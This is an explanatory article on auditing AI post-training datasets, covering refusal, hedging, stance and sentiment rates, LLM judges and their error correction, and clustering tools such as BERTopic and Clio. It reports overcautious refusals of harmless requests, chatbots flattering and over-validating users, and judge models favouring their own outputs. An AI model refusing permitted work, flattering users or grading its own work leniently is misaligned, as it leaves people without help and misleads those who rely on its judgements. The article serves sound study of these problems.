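# Dataset-level statistics and comparison methods for auditing AI training data

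## What is measured in a dataset-level audit, and against what?

A dataset-level audit measures a collection of training data as a whole, usually before a developer trains a language model on it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training, which covers everything after that, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of an assistant's manner, such as how readily it refuses, how often it hedges and whether it flatters, comes from the far smaller body of post-training data. An auditor counts features such as refusals, hedging and flattery in the dataset under review, called the candidate dataset, and compares the counts with those from a second collection, called the reference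 dataset.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses to given prompts. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) write an SFT dataset as D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ is its response. One pair might consist of the question "Should I leave my permanent post for a job at a start-up?" and a 200-word answer that weighs salary, savings and interest in the work, then recommends staying. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each word of that answer, given the question.

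Each record in a preference dataset has one prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. The chosen poem follows this rule. The rejected one comes from a model that received the request without the rule, so it is a passable poem that doesn't follow it. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

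Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the rejected response, and both may be wrong. Counting only the chosen responses can therefore mislead an auditor. If 70% of the chosen responses recommend the safer of two jobs, and 70% of the rejected responses do too, the labels don't directly train a model to favour the safer job.

SFT datasets are usually much larger than preference datasets. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, estimated how many examples three openly documented models saw in training, counting repeated passes over the data. The SFT examples outnumbered the preference examples about 7 to 1 for Tülu 3, 17 to 1 for Olmo 3 and 43 to 1 for SmolLM3.

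### Why models write so much of the data

People wrote the first post-training datasets because no model could do it well enough. According to Lambert, stronger models now write better SFT responses than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Models' advantage is less clear for preference data, and leading laboratories still prize human judgements. Human preference labels also cost a dollar or more each, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent.

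Time is the other constraint. Seven experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law took roughly a year to prepare the dataset described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026). They wrote some responses from scratch and edited others that models had drafted, producing about 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs. By comparison, the SFT stage in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the published procedure for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used 2.1 million examples.

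*Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, lists synthetic (model-written) examples among the SFT data for its reasoning version. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the practice extends to preference data by breaking down one Olmo 3 preference set. In 125,000 of its pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected response from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. The labels in those pairs depend on which model wrote the response, so any habit, good or bad, that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks is associated with the "chosen" label. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

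Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". A thousand human writers disagree with one another, so many of their quirks cancel out, but a single model that writes a hundred thousand answers repeats the same quirk throughout. Each answer may look sensible on its own, because the quirk is visible only in the dataset as a whole.

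### What one answer cannot show

When someone must choose between a secure job and a more interesting, riskier one, and either choice would be reasonable, a perfectly balanced adviser would recommend the secure job half the time. A reviewer therefore can't tell from one such recommendation whether the dataset is balanced. If 70% of a large number of answers to questions like this recommend the secure job, the dataset leans toward secure jobs.

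A handful of examples is also not enough to show that a dataset leans. A reviewer who reads 20 answers from the leaning dataset should expect about 14 recommendations for the secure job. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 20 tosses about 6% of the time, so a careful reviewer could still attribute the result to chance. Reading every example is rarely practical. At one minute each, 2.1 million examples would take 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years of full-time work.

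Even a patient reader would miss some patterns, because they lie in how two properties occur together. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the Tülu 3 data came from a single coding dataset. A coding question that contains "elucidate" isn't a problem by itself, but across the dataset ornate wording tends to occur with answers full of code. Auditors have to count by source to notice this. Murray and colleagues observe that developers assemble post-training data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never audit the combined result.

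### From texts to numbers

The basic unit of an audit is the attribute: a property, stated in words, that a single text has or lacks. "Refuses the request" is an attribute, and so is "recommends the safer option". An attribute can also describe a prompt, as "uses formal vocabulary" does. The rate of an attribute is the share of texts that have it:

rate = (texts with the attribute) / (texts examined)

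Auditors need to choose the denominator as carefully as the attribute. Suppose 1,400 of the 20,000 answers in a dataset recommend the safer of two jobs. That is 7% of all the answers, but if only 2,000 of the questions pose such a choice, it is 70% of the answers that could have had the attribute.

Auditors need a way to decide whether each text has the attribute they are measuring. A word search can find "elucidate", but it can't detect whether a text accepts the questioner's premise. For attributes like the latter, auditors mostly use a judge, a language model that reads each text and applies a written rubric. In *Social Sycophancy*, for example, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how far chatbots go to protect a user's self-image when they give personal advice. They asked GPT-4o for a yes-or-no label on each of several attributes, including emotional validation (comfort and empathy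 without criticism) and indirect language (hedged suggestions instead of plain advice).

To check the labels, three annotators reviewed 150 texts for each measure. The judge agreed with their majority verdict at least roughly 83% of the time on every measure, which is enough to establish a gap of 50 percentage points between two datasets but only weak support for a gap of three.

Auditors also need a way to compare texts without naming an attribute first. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often several hundred long, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cheng and colleagues used embeddings to group a large pool of questions by subject and kept only the groups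 of personal questions with no clear right answer, 3,027 in all. Murray and colleagues embedded the attributes themselves, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" fell into the same group although they share no words.

### Choosing the reference

Most rates mean little without a comparison. Murray and colleagues report that 23% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets of the same collection. Without the second figure, an auditor might dismiss the first as normal for mathematics.

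Suppose a company is considering 20,000 synthetic answers to everyday advice questions about money, family, health and work as training data. It also has 20,000 earlier answers to the same questions, from the previous version of the dataset. In 2,000 of the questions, someone is choosing between a secure job and a riskier one. The new answers recommend the secure job 1,400 times (70%), and the earlier answers recommend it 1,000 times (50%).

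An earlier version of the dataset is a convenient reference because comparing against it isolates what has changed, but the comparison misses anything the two versions share. If the earlier answers had also favoured the secure job 70% of the time, the comparison would have shown no difference, and the lean would have carried over into the new dataset unnoticed.

Comparing models' answers with human answers to the same prompts can reveal a tendency that successive generations of models share. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, eight models gave emotional validation in 76% of their answers on average, compared with 22% for people, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. The models also accepted the questioner's framing in 90% of cases, a rate that is less alarming given that people did so in 60%. The same judge has to label both sets of answers, or a difference between judges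 will look like a difference between datasets. Human answers are not a standard of correctness, since people who advise strangers may well offer too little comfort, and Cheng and colleagues say they do not treat them as one.

The remaining option is a written target, a document that describes what the answers should be like. The experts who worked with Sencar and colleagues had a framework under which responses should, among other things, separate factual claims from moral judgements and acknowledge legitimate disagreement among scholars. Unlike an old dataset or a human one, a written target specifies what is desirable, but it seldom includes numbers. The experts' framework also allowed for personal choice and for questions with no single right answer. An auditor still has to turn the document's sentences into attributes and decide how far a rate may be from an even split before it counts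 as a fault.

### Why the prompts should match

The 20-point gap in the invented case is informative because both sets of answers respond to the same questions. Suppose instead that the questions differ, and that in both datasets 80% of the answers to people with children to support recommend the secure job, compared with 40% of the answers to everyone else. If people with children to support ask three quarters of the questions in the new dataset, its overall rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. If they ask one quarter of the questions in the old one, its overall rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The gap is again 20 points, even though the rate for each group is the same in both datasets.

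Real data shows the same dependence on subject. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, questions about romantic relationships drew significantly more emotional validation than other questions, from both people and models. A dataset with more of these questions would score higher on validation, whether people or models wrote the answers.

Matching also lets an auditor follow individual questions. In the invented case, 900 of the 2,000 career questions might receive the secure recommendation in both versions and 500 in neither, while 500 switch to it and 100 switch away. A reviewer can then read the 500 that switched to it, which is a far better use of time than reading a random sample. Preference data is already matched, because the chosen and rejected responses share a prompt. Cheng and colleagues compared chosen and rejected responses to 1,404 advice questions from existing preference datasets.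 The chosen responses had significantly more validation and indirect language, but there was no difference in how often the responses accepted the questioner's framing.

Comparing chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt can still mislead. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) note in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that chosen responses may be longer than rejected ones, and a longer text is more likely to show almost any property. They therefore compare the chosen-minus-rejected difference within one group of examples with the same difference in the rest of the dataset, rather than with zero. They also warn against relying on a single overall rate. If refusals are more common among the chosen responses, the data may reward refusing dangerous requests, which a developer may want, or refusing harmless requests for advice. An auditor has to split the rate by type of prompt to tell which.

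### Contents and effects

What a dataset contains and what a model will learn from it are separate questions. An auditor can answer the first from the texts alone by counting, subject to the judge's errors, and the result doesn't depend on which model later trains on the data. Sometimes this is enough, for instance when a company wants to know whether a supplier's answers follow its written target.

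The second question is about a change in a particular model, and the direct way to answer it is to train the model and measure the change. Ye and colleagues give the model a set of test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and a judge scores its responses for some behaviour. They conclude that the dataset produced the behaviour only if the score after fine-tuning is above the 95% confidence interval for the score before it.

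A rate in the data does not translate directly into a change in the model's behaviour. A model that already recommends the secure job 70% of the time may not change at all after training on the 20,000 new answers. Another might move from 40% to 60%, or also grow more cautious about investments and travel, which would be a side effect because it falls outside the subject of the data. Such effects are hard to predict from the text. In a study by Ye and colleagues, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples of ordinary-looking datasets and tried to pick a behaviour that the data induced. They succeeded in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat the differences they find in a dataset as hypotheses about what a model may learn, and test them by comparing the model's responses before and after training.

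## How are rates of stance, refusal, hedging and sentiment measured?

Calculating the 70% figure for the career questions required identifying which answers recommend the secure job, which is easy for most answers. It is often harder to decide whether an answer takes a side on a policy, refuses, hedges or sounds cheerful, and readers of the same texts disagree about a fair number of them. An auditor has to write rules for borderline cases before counting and allow for labelling mistakes afterwards.

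### What counts as an instance

Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a named target. Sentiment is the text's emotional tone, regardless of target. "I'm delighted that the council has thrown out the data center" has positive sentiment but a stance against the data center. A stance rubric has to name the target, because the same sentence favours the council. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, the target is always data center development and the labels are favourable, neutral and against.

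An answer can also be biased without stating an opinion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists "asymmetric coverage" as a form of bias, in which the response stresses one perspective or omits others on a question with several legitimate viewpoints, when the user hasn't asked for one side. Every sentence in such an answer may be neutral, so a rubric that checks only for stated opinions will miss the bias.

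A sentiment rubric has to specify whether the label follows the event or the tone. For example, "I'm so sorry you lost your job, but you handled it with real courage" describes a bad event in warm language. For advice data, the tone is probably the better choice, because SFT trains a model to imitate how the answers are written.

A response counts as a refusal if it withholds what the user asked for. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels responses by what they deliver, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or do the reverse. Full compliance delivers the whole task, partial compliance a recognisable part of it, and non-compliance none of it. Most of the difficulty in labelling comes from partial compliance. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to annihilate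 the bed bugs in a house. The model replies that it can't give specific pest control advice, then offers general information. The three annotators disagreed on whether this was a refusal.

Rubrics differ on which borderline replies count as refusals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the actionable details. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, the same reply could count as partial compliance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) separates explicit refusal from pushback, where the model says the request is illegal or its premise is false but doesn't decline. Two correct audits of the same data could therefore report different refusal rates.

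Whether a refusal was justified should have its own label. OpenAI's definition of a political refusal, for instance, covers only refusals without a valid justification under the company's written rules for its models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) sorts refusals by the reason given: too little evidence, safety, or no clear reason. It treats a hedged answer as an attempt to answer.

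Hedging is language that weakens the commitment to a claim, such as "might", "perhaps" or "it depends". Some hedging is warranted. "Nobody can know whether the start-up will survive its second year, so ask to see its accounts" states what is uncertain and what would reduce the uncertainty. "It might perhaps be worth considering whether a change could suit you" makes no definite claim and gives no reason for its caution. Since both sentences are hedged, an auditor who objects only to the second kind needs a further question, such as whether the text explains what is uncertain and why.

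### Keyword lists, classifiers and judges

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect refusals, which also work for stance, hedging and sentiment. The first is a keyword list, which marks any text that contains certain phrases. The second is a classifier, a model that has learned the label from examples, and the third is a judge.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges with a keyword list: "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". A match doesn't count if a negation such as "not" or "never" occurs in the three words before it. The counts are reproducible, but the method doesn't separate doubt from permission ("tenants may keep a cat") or politeness ("you may want to call first"), let alone warranted doubt from empty hedging.

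Refusal phrases are more distinctive. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a pattern filter flagged 67 responses, and a manual check confirmed 63 as refusals, a precision of 94%. In all four errors, the filter had matched a phrase in the middle of a substantive answer. Such a check covers only flagged texts, so it can't show how many refusals the filter missed. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that a keyword list missed 41 of 94 refusals.

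Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. If an auditor searches for "I'm sorry" in a candidate dataset from a 2026 model and a reference dataset from a 2024 model, the count will be much lower in the candidate dataset even if the true refusal rates are the same. The 94% precision above may not hold for newer models either, because every confirmed refusal came from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and Li and colleagues observed that the Llama 3.1 models often refuse with a stock formula.

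A classifier's accuracy depends on the examples it is trained on. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) labeled whether hosts and guests agreed with each other. Small classifiers reached barely 55% accuracy, while a larger fine-tuned language model reached 89%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small classifiers were trained on a small hand-coded set, while the larger model also had about 1,700 pairs from crowd workers.

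LLM judges need a rubric but no training, and an auditor can change the attribute being measured by rewriting a sentence of the rubric. Li and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.5, the same codebook that the human annotators used, with 25 worked examples. The judge refused to label the text in 0.5% of cases. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) lost 9.7% of their judges' labels to missing or malformed output. If the unlabeled texts differ from the rest, as they probably do when a judge refuses to label harmful material, the rate among the labeled texts will differ from the rate in the full set.

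### Agreement with people

Raw agreement can look high merely because one label is common. If two labellers each call 90% of texts refusals, at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, two labellers who agreed on 91% of texts would have a kappa of only 0.5.

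Joad and colleagues tested two refusal labellers on responses to 450 prompts, a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. On the 401 responses where all three annotators agreed, WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched their label 96.3% of the time, and a phrase list matched it 90.0% of the time. On the full set, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time.

Human annotators disagree most about partial refusals. Two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on 95.8% of responses overall, but their agreement was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and 49% for partial refusals.

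Stance is harder for both people and models to label. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two annotators and the language model phi-4 labelled whether each of 150 sentences expressed a stance. The model agreed with each annotator less than the annotators agreed with each other.

| Attribute | Labeller | Kappa with people | Kappa between people | Source |
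|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Phrase list | 0.80 | 0.79–0.91 | Joad and colleagues |
| Refusal | Trained classifier (WildGuard) | 0.93 | 0.79–0.91 | Joad and colleagues |
| Refusal | Keyword list | 0.54 | 0.81 | Quan and colleagues |
| Refusal | Language model fine-tuned on human refusal labels | 0.80 | 0.81 | Quan and colleagues |
| Refusal | Judge (GPT-5.5) | 0.86 | 1.00 | Li and colleagues |
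| Stance | Judge (phi-4) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.77 | *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* |

In other recent tests of stance labels, model judges did about as well as people. Four raters in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In 94% of comparisons, the model was at least as close to the consensus of three raters as the fourth rater was. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three judges rated 200 texts. The average correlation was 0.77 among the people and 0.79 among the judges. The people gave exactly the same rating only 54.5% of the time, but were within one step of each other in 90.6% of cases.

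*The Infrastructure Divide* treats agreement between people (a kappa of 0.786) as the practical ceiling for a judge. This is reasonable for single texts but can mislead for a rate, because the disagreements of several people partly cancel out, whereas one judge that leans slightly toward "against" repeats that bias across thousands of texts.

A judge that labels one attribute accurately may not do so for another. Li and colleagues' judge did well on whether a response complied but reached a kappa of only 0.59 on whether it proposed a morally better alternative. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 such alternatives that people had marked. The same study also labelled hedges, and its judge agreed with the human labels on all 77 refusals, but none of these contained a hedge, so the agreement doesn't show whether the judge can detect one. An auditor who wants to count hedges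 needs to test the judge on a sample that contains many of them.

### The interval around a rate

Suppose the company from the earlier example suspects that its new advice answers hedge more than the old ones. An auditor draws 2,000 answers at random from each dataset. A judge marks 600 of the candidate answers as hedged (30%) and 480 of the reference answers (24%). For a rate p among n texts, the usual 95% confidence interval is

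p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

That gives 28.0% to 32.0% for the candidate and 22.1% to 25.9% for the reference. For the difference, the two variances add:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The difference is 6 points, with an interval of about 3.3 to 8.7. With four times as many answers, the interval would be half as wide. The formula assumes that the two samples are independent. If both contain answers to the same questions, comparing the answers in pairs will usually give a narrower interval. The formula also assumes that the auditor chose a single attribute in advance. An auditor who tests a hundred attributes should expect some false alarms.

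This interval accounts only for sampling error. It estimates the gap in the judge's labels across all 40,000 answers, which is the actual gap in hedging only if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes on a yes-or-no attribute. Sensitivity is the share of truly hedged answers that the judge marks as hedged. Specificity is the share of unhedged answers that it leaves unmarked. The observed rate mixes correct marks with false ones:

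observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the candidate's true rate is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 31.25% and the reference's is (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 23.75%. The true rates differ by 7.5 points, compared with 6 points for the measured rates.

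The difference grows because the judge's errors move every measured rate toward a fixed point, which is 25% for this judge. Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. The two datasets lie on either side of it. When a judge has the same error rates on both datasets, its errors shrink the gap between them, here to 80% of its true size.

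If the auditor knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the corrected interval for the difference would be about 4.1 to 10.9 points. In practice, the auditor estimates both from a calibration set of texts that people have also labelled. With 100 hedged and 100 unhedged answers in that set, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an uncertainty of roughly ±5 points in the candidate's own rate, twice what it would be if the error rates were known. Running the judge on more answers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten texts of each kind to find out which kind annotators should label more of. The difference between the datasets is much less affected, because the false marks are the same in both and cancel in the subtraction, so its interval remains about 4 to 11 points.

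The denominator in the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. For example, at a J of 0.2, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

### When the judge errs more on one dataset

The calculation above used the same sensitivity and specificity for both datasets. Suppose the new answers say "you may want to" more often, out of politeness, and the judge misclassifies this as doubt. If its specificity were 0.87 on the new answers and 0.95 on the old ones, a true rate of 23.75% in both datasets would produce observed rates of 30% and 24%, a 6-point gap due entirely to the judge's errors.

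In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw labels made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, and mediocre on Qwen's, with a J of 0.38. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration set increased the error. Gemma then appeared 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. On mathematics questions, the models were almost tied and the judges were better, but the raw labels still showed gaps of about 4 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each group of texts, with an interval for the difference, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between groups.

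High overall agreement between a model's labels and people's does not prevent wrong conclusions. In simulations of rating-scale data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that uncorrected tests gave too many false positives at an agreement of 0.90, and that the false-positive rate was acceptable only above 0.99. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that models' labelling errors led to wrong conclusions in 31–50% of cases across 37 annotation tasks.

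### Known biases of judges

A judge's error rates are likely to differ between datasets when the datasets differ in something that biases the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several such factors, including length, emotional language and the order of the texts. Order matters only when a judge compares two texts, but length and emotional language can also bias a judge that labels one text at a time. An auditor should be especially wary of stance labels when one dataset is much more cheerful than the other.

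Better judge models are less affected by answer order and padding. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12–15% of those of the much stronger MiniMax models. Adding meaningless padding changed 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and about 13% of those of the MiniMax models.

Models used as judges can also be too lenient. Jain and colleagues had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, giving a J of around 0.2. Overall accuracy obscured the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A majority vote of all 14 models caught 19% of the invalid items. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected raised that to 31%, which is still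 poor. For an auditor, the risk is greatest when a rubric tests whether an answer meets a standard, such as "presents both sides fairly", and most answers do.

Judges can also be more lenient toward text like their own. This matters for synthetic data, where the judge may well come from the same family as the model that wrote the candidate answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", to rule out differences in taste. When an output failed a requirement, judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. The most extreme ratio was 20 to 1, for GPT-5 on coding problems, but GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, so the ratio compares small error rates. Several judges showed no clear bias. On a medical benchmark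 with more subjective requirements, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and two Llama judges were stricter with their own outputs than with those of other models.

Hiding who wrote a text does little to stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the rubric did not change this bias, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%.

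These experiments all test judgments of whether a text is good or meets a requirement, so they don't show whether a judge overlooks or over-reports hedging in its own family's prose. A sensible precaution is to use a judge from a family that wrote neither dataset, or judges from several families. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Adding judges from the same family helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated a correlation above 0.94 between the errors of Qwen3 judges. Switching judges between the datasets is risky even if the rubric stays the same. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that two models given the same even-handedness rubric seemed to weigh its parts differently, with Claude putting more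 emphasis on comparable substance and presentation.

### What a small human sample adds

Prediction-powered inference combines many labels from a judge with a few from people. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(judge's rate on the texts that only the judge labelled) + (human rate − judge's rate on the texts that both labelled)

The second term measures the judge's error directly on the dataset under review. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased, as long as people label a random sample.

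Suppose people label 200 of the 2,000 candidate answers and mark 62 as hedged (31%). The judge marks 59 of the same 200 (29.5%), missing ten that people marked as hedged and wrongly adding seven others. The correction is the difference between the two rates, +1.5 points. Adding it to the judge's rate on the other 1,800 answers, about 30.1%, gives an estimate of 31.6%, give or take 4.6 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 31%, give or take 6.4 points.

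The auditor then does the same for the reference dataset, with another 200 human labels. Each dataset now has its own correction, so it no longer matters if the judge errs more on one than on the other. But the interval is wider. If the difference again comes out at 7.5 points, the interval will run from roughly 1 to 14, compared with 4 to 11 under the assumption of equal errors. An auditor who needs a narrower interval has to collect more human labels.

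A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's labels by how informative they are. If the labels are uninformative, their weight falls toward zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ was the only method that got the direction of the difference right, but it estimated the 4.8-point difference at about 14 points.

The auditor needs fewer human labels when the judge's labels correlate more strongly with the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number needed falls by a fraction of about R², the square of this correlation. R² is about 0.65 for the judge in the example, so the auditor could save up to roughly two thirds of the human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) cautions that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice, partly because a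 model's predictions can be good for some kinds of text and poor for others.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older sensitivity and specificity formula when the human labels come from a different collection, such as last year's dataset. Prediction-powered estimates can be biased in that case, but the formula still works if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Fiedler's results suggest testing that assumption on some labels from each dataset.

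People usually label a sample in batches and would like to stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough, but an ordinary 95% interval loses its coverage guarantee if the auditor keeps checking it and uses it to decide when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops, and uses the LLM judge's labels to choose which texts people should read next.

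## How can reviewers find the topics and personas in a dataset?

Two datasets can have the same refusal rate even though their answers to particular kinds of question are very different. Suppose 10% of the company's 20,000 advice questions are about something hazardous, such as how to mix a stronger pesticide at home. Another 10% are medical, and the remaining 80%, including the career questions, are neither.

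| Type of question | Share of questions | Refusal rate, reference | Refusal rate, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| Medical | 10% | 3% | 28% |
| Other | 80% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| All | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Each overall refusal rate is an average weighted by share. For the reference, 0.10 × 45% + 0.10 × 3% + 0.80 × 0.25% = 5.0%, and for the candidate, 0.10 × 20% + 0.10 × 28% + 0.80 × 0.25% = 5.0%. Both versions contain 1,000 refusals, but the candidate has 500 fewer refusals of hazardous requests and 500 more of medical questions. The company might well object to both changes.

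This table is easy to make once the questions are sorted by type, but in most datasets they aren't, and an auditor may not know which types to look for. Clustering helps because it groups similar texts without a predefined list of types.

### Building the clusters

Most clustering tools embed each text, compress the embeddings, group the texts whose embeddings lie close together, name each group and arrange the names in a hierarchy. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a widely used open-source tool of this kind. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the one Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. The two tools differ at almost every step.

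BERTopic embeds the text itself, while Clio has a small Claude model answer a question about each conversation in a sentence or two, then embeds the answer. The question determines what the clusters are about. Asking "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" produces clusters of tasks, while asking about the user's prompting style would produce clusters of styles.

An embedding may contain 768 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions the nearest text can be almost as far away as the farthest. BERTopic therefore uses a method called UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, while keeping neighbouring texts close together where possible. Clio clusters the full embeddings and uses UMAP only to draw a two-dimensional map for analysts.

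Clio groups the embeddings with k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Every text ends up in a cluster, even if it fits poorly. BERTopic uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and labels the texts between them as outliers. The number of clusters depends on the data and on settings such as the minimum cluster size.

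BERTopic names a cluster by its most distinctive words. It joins all the texts in the cluster into one long document and gives each word t in cluster c a weight:

weight = (count of t in c) × log(1 + A / count of t in all clusters)

Here A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000, and "the" occurs 50,000 times in the whole dataset and 500 times in one cluster. Its weight in that cluster is 500 × log(1.2), or about 91. "Mortgage" occurs only 200 times in the dataset, but 150 of those are in this cluster, so its weight is 150 × log(51), or about 590. The method produces a list of keywords, which an auditor still has to interpret.

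Clio names each cluster by showing Claude 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, then asking for a name that distinguishes the first set from the second. Without the outside examples, a model could give a dozen clusters the same name, such as "Help with homework".

BERTopic builds a hierarchy by repeatedly merging the rarest topic with the most similar one until it reaches the number of topics the user wants. In Clio, Claude proposes broader categories for about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category, and then renames each category to fit the clusters in it. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so the company's 20,000 questions would cost about $10.

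### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations about 20 known subjects, in 15 languages. Clio formed small clusters on its own and then assigned each to one of the 20 subjects. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test supplied the subjects, so it doesn't show that Clio would have found them itself. When Clio built its own categories from the same data, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

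On 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations. For an audit of refusals, 84% is the more relevant figure, since many refusals are responses to harmful requests.

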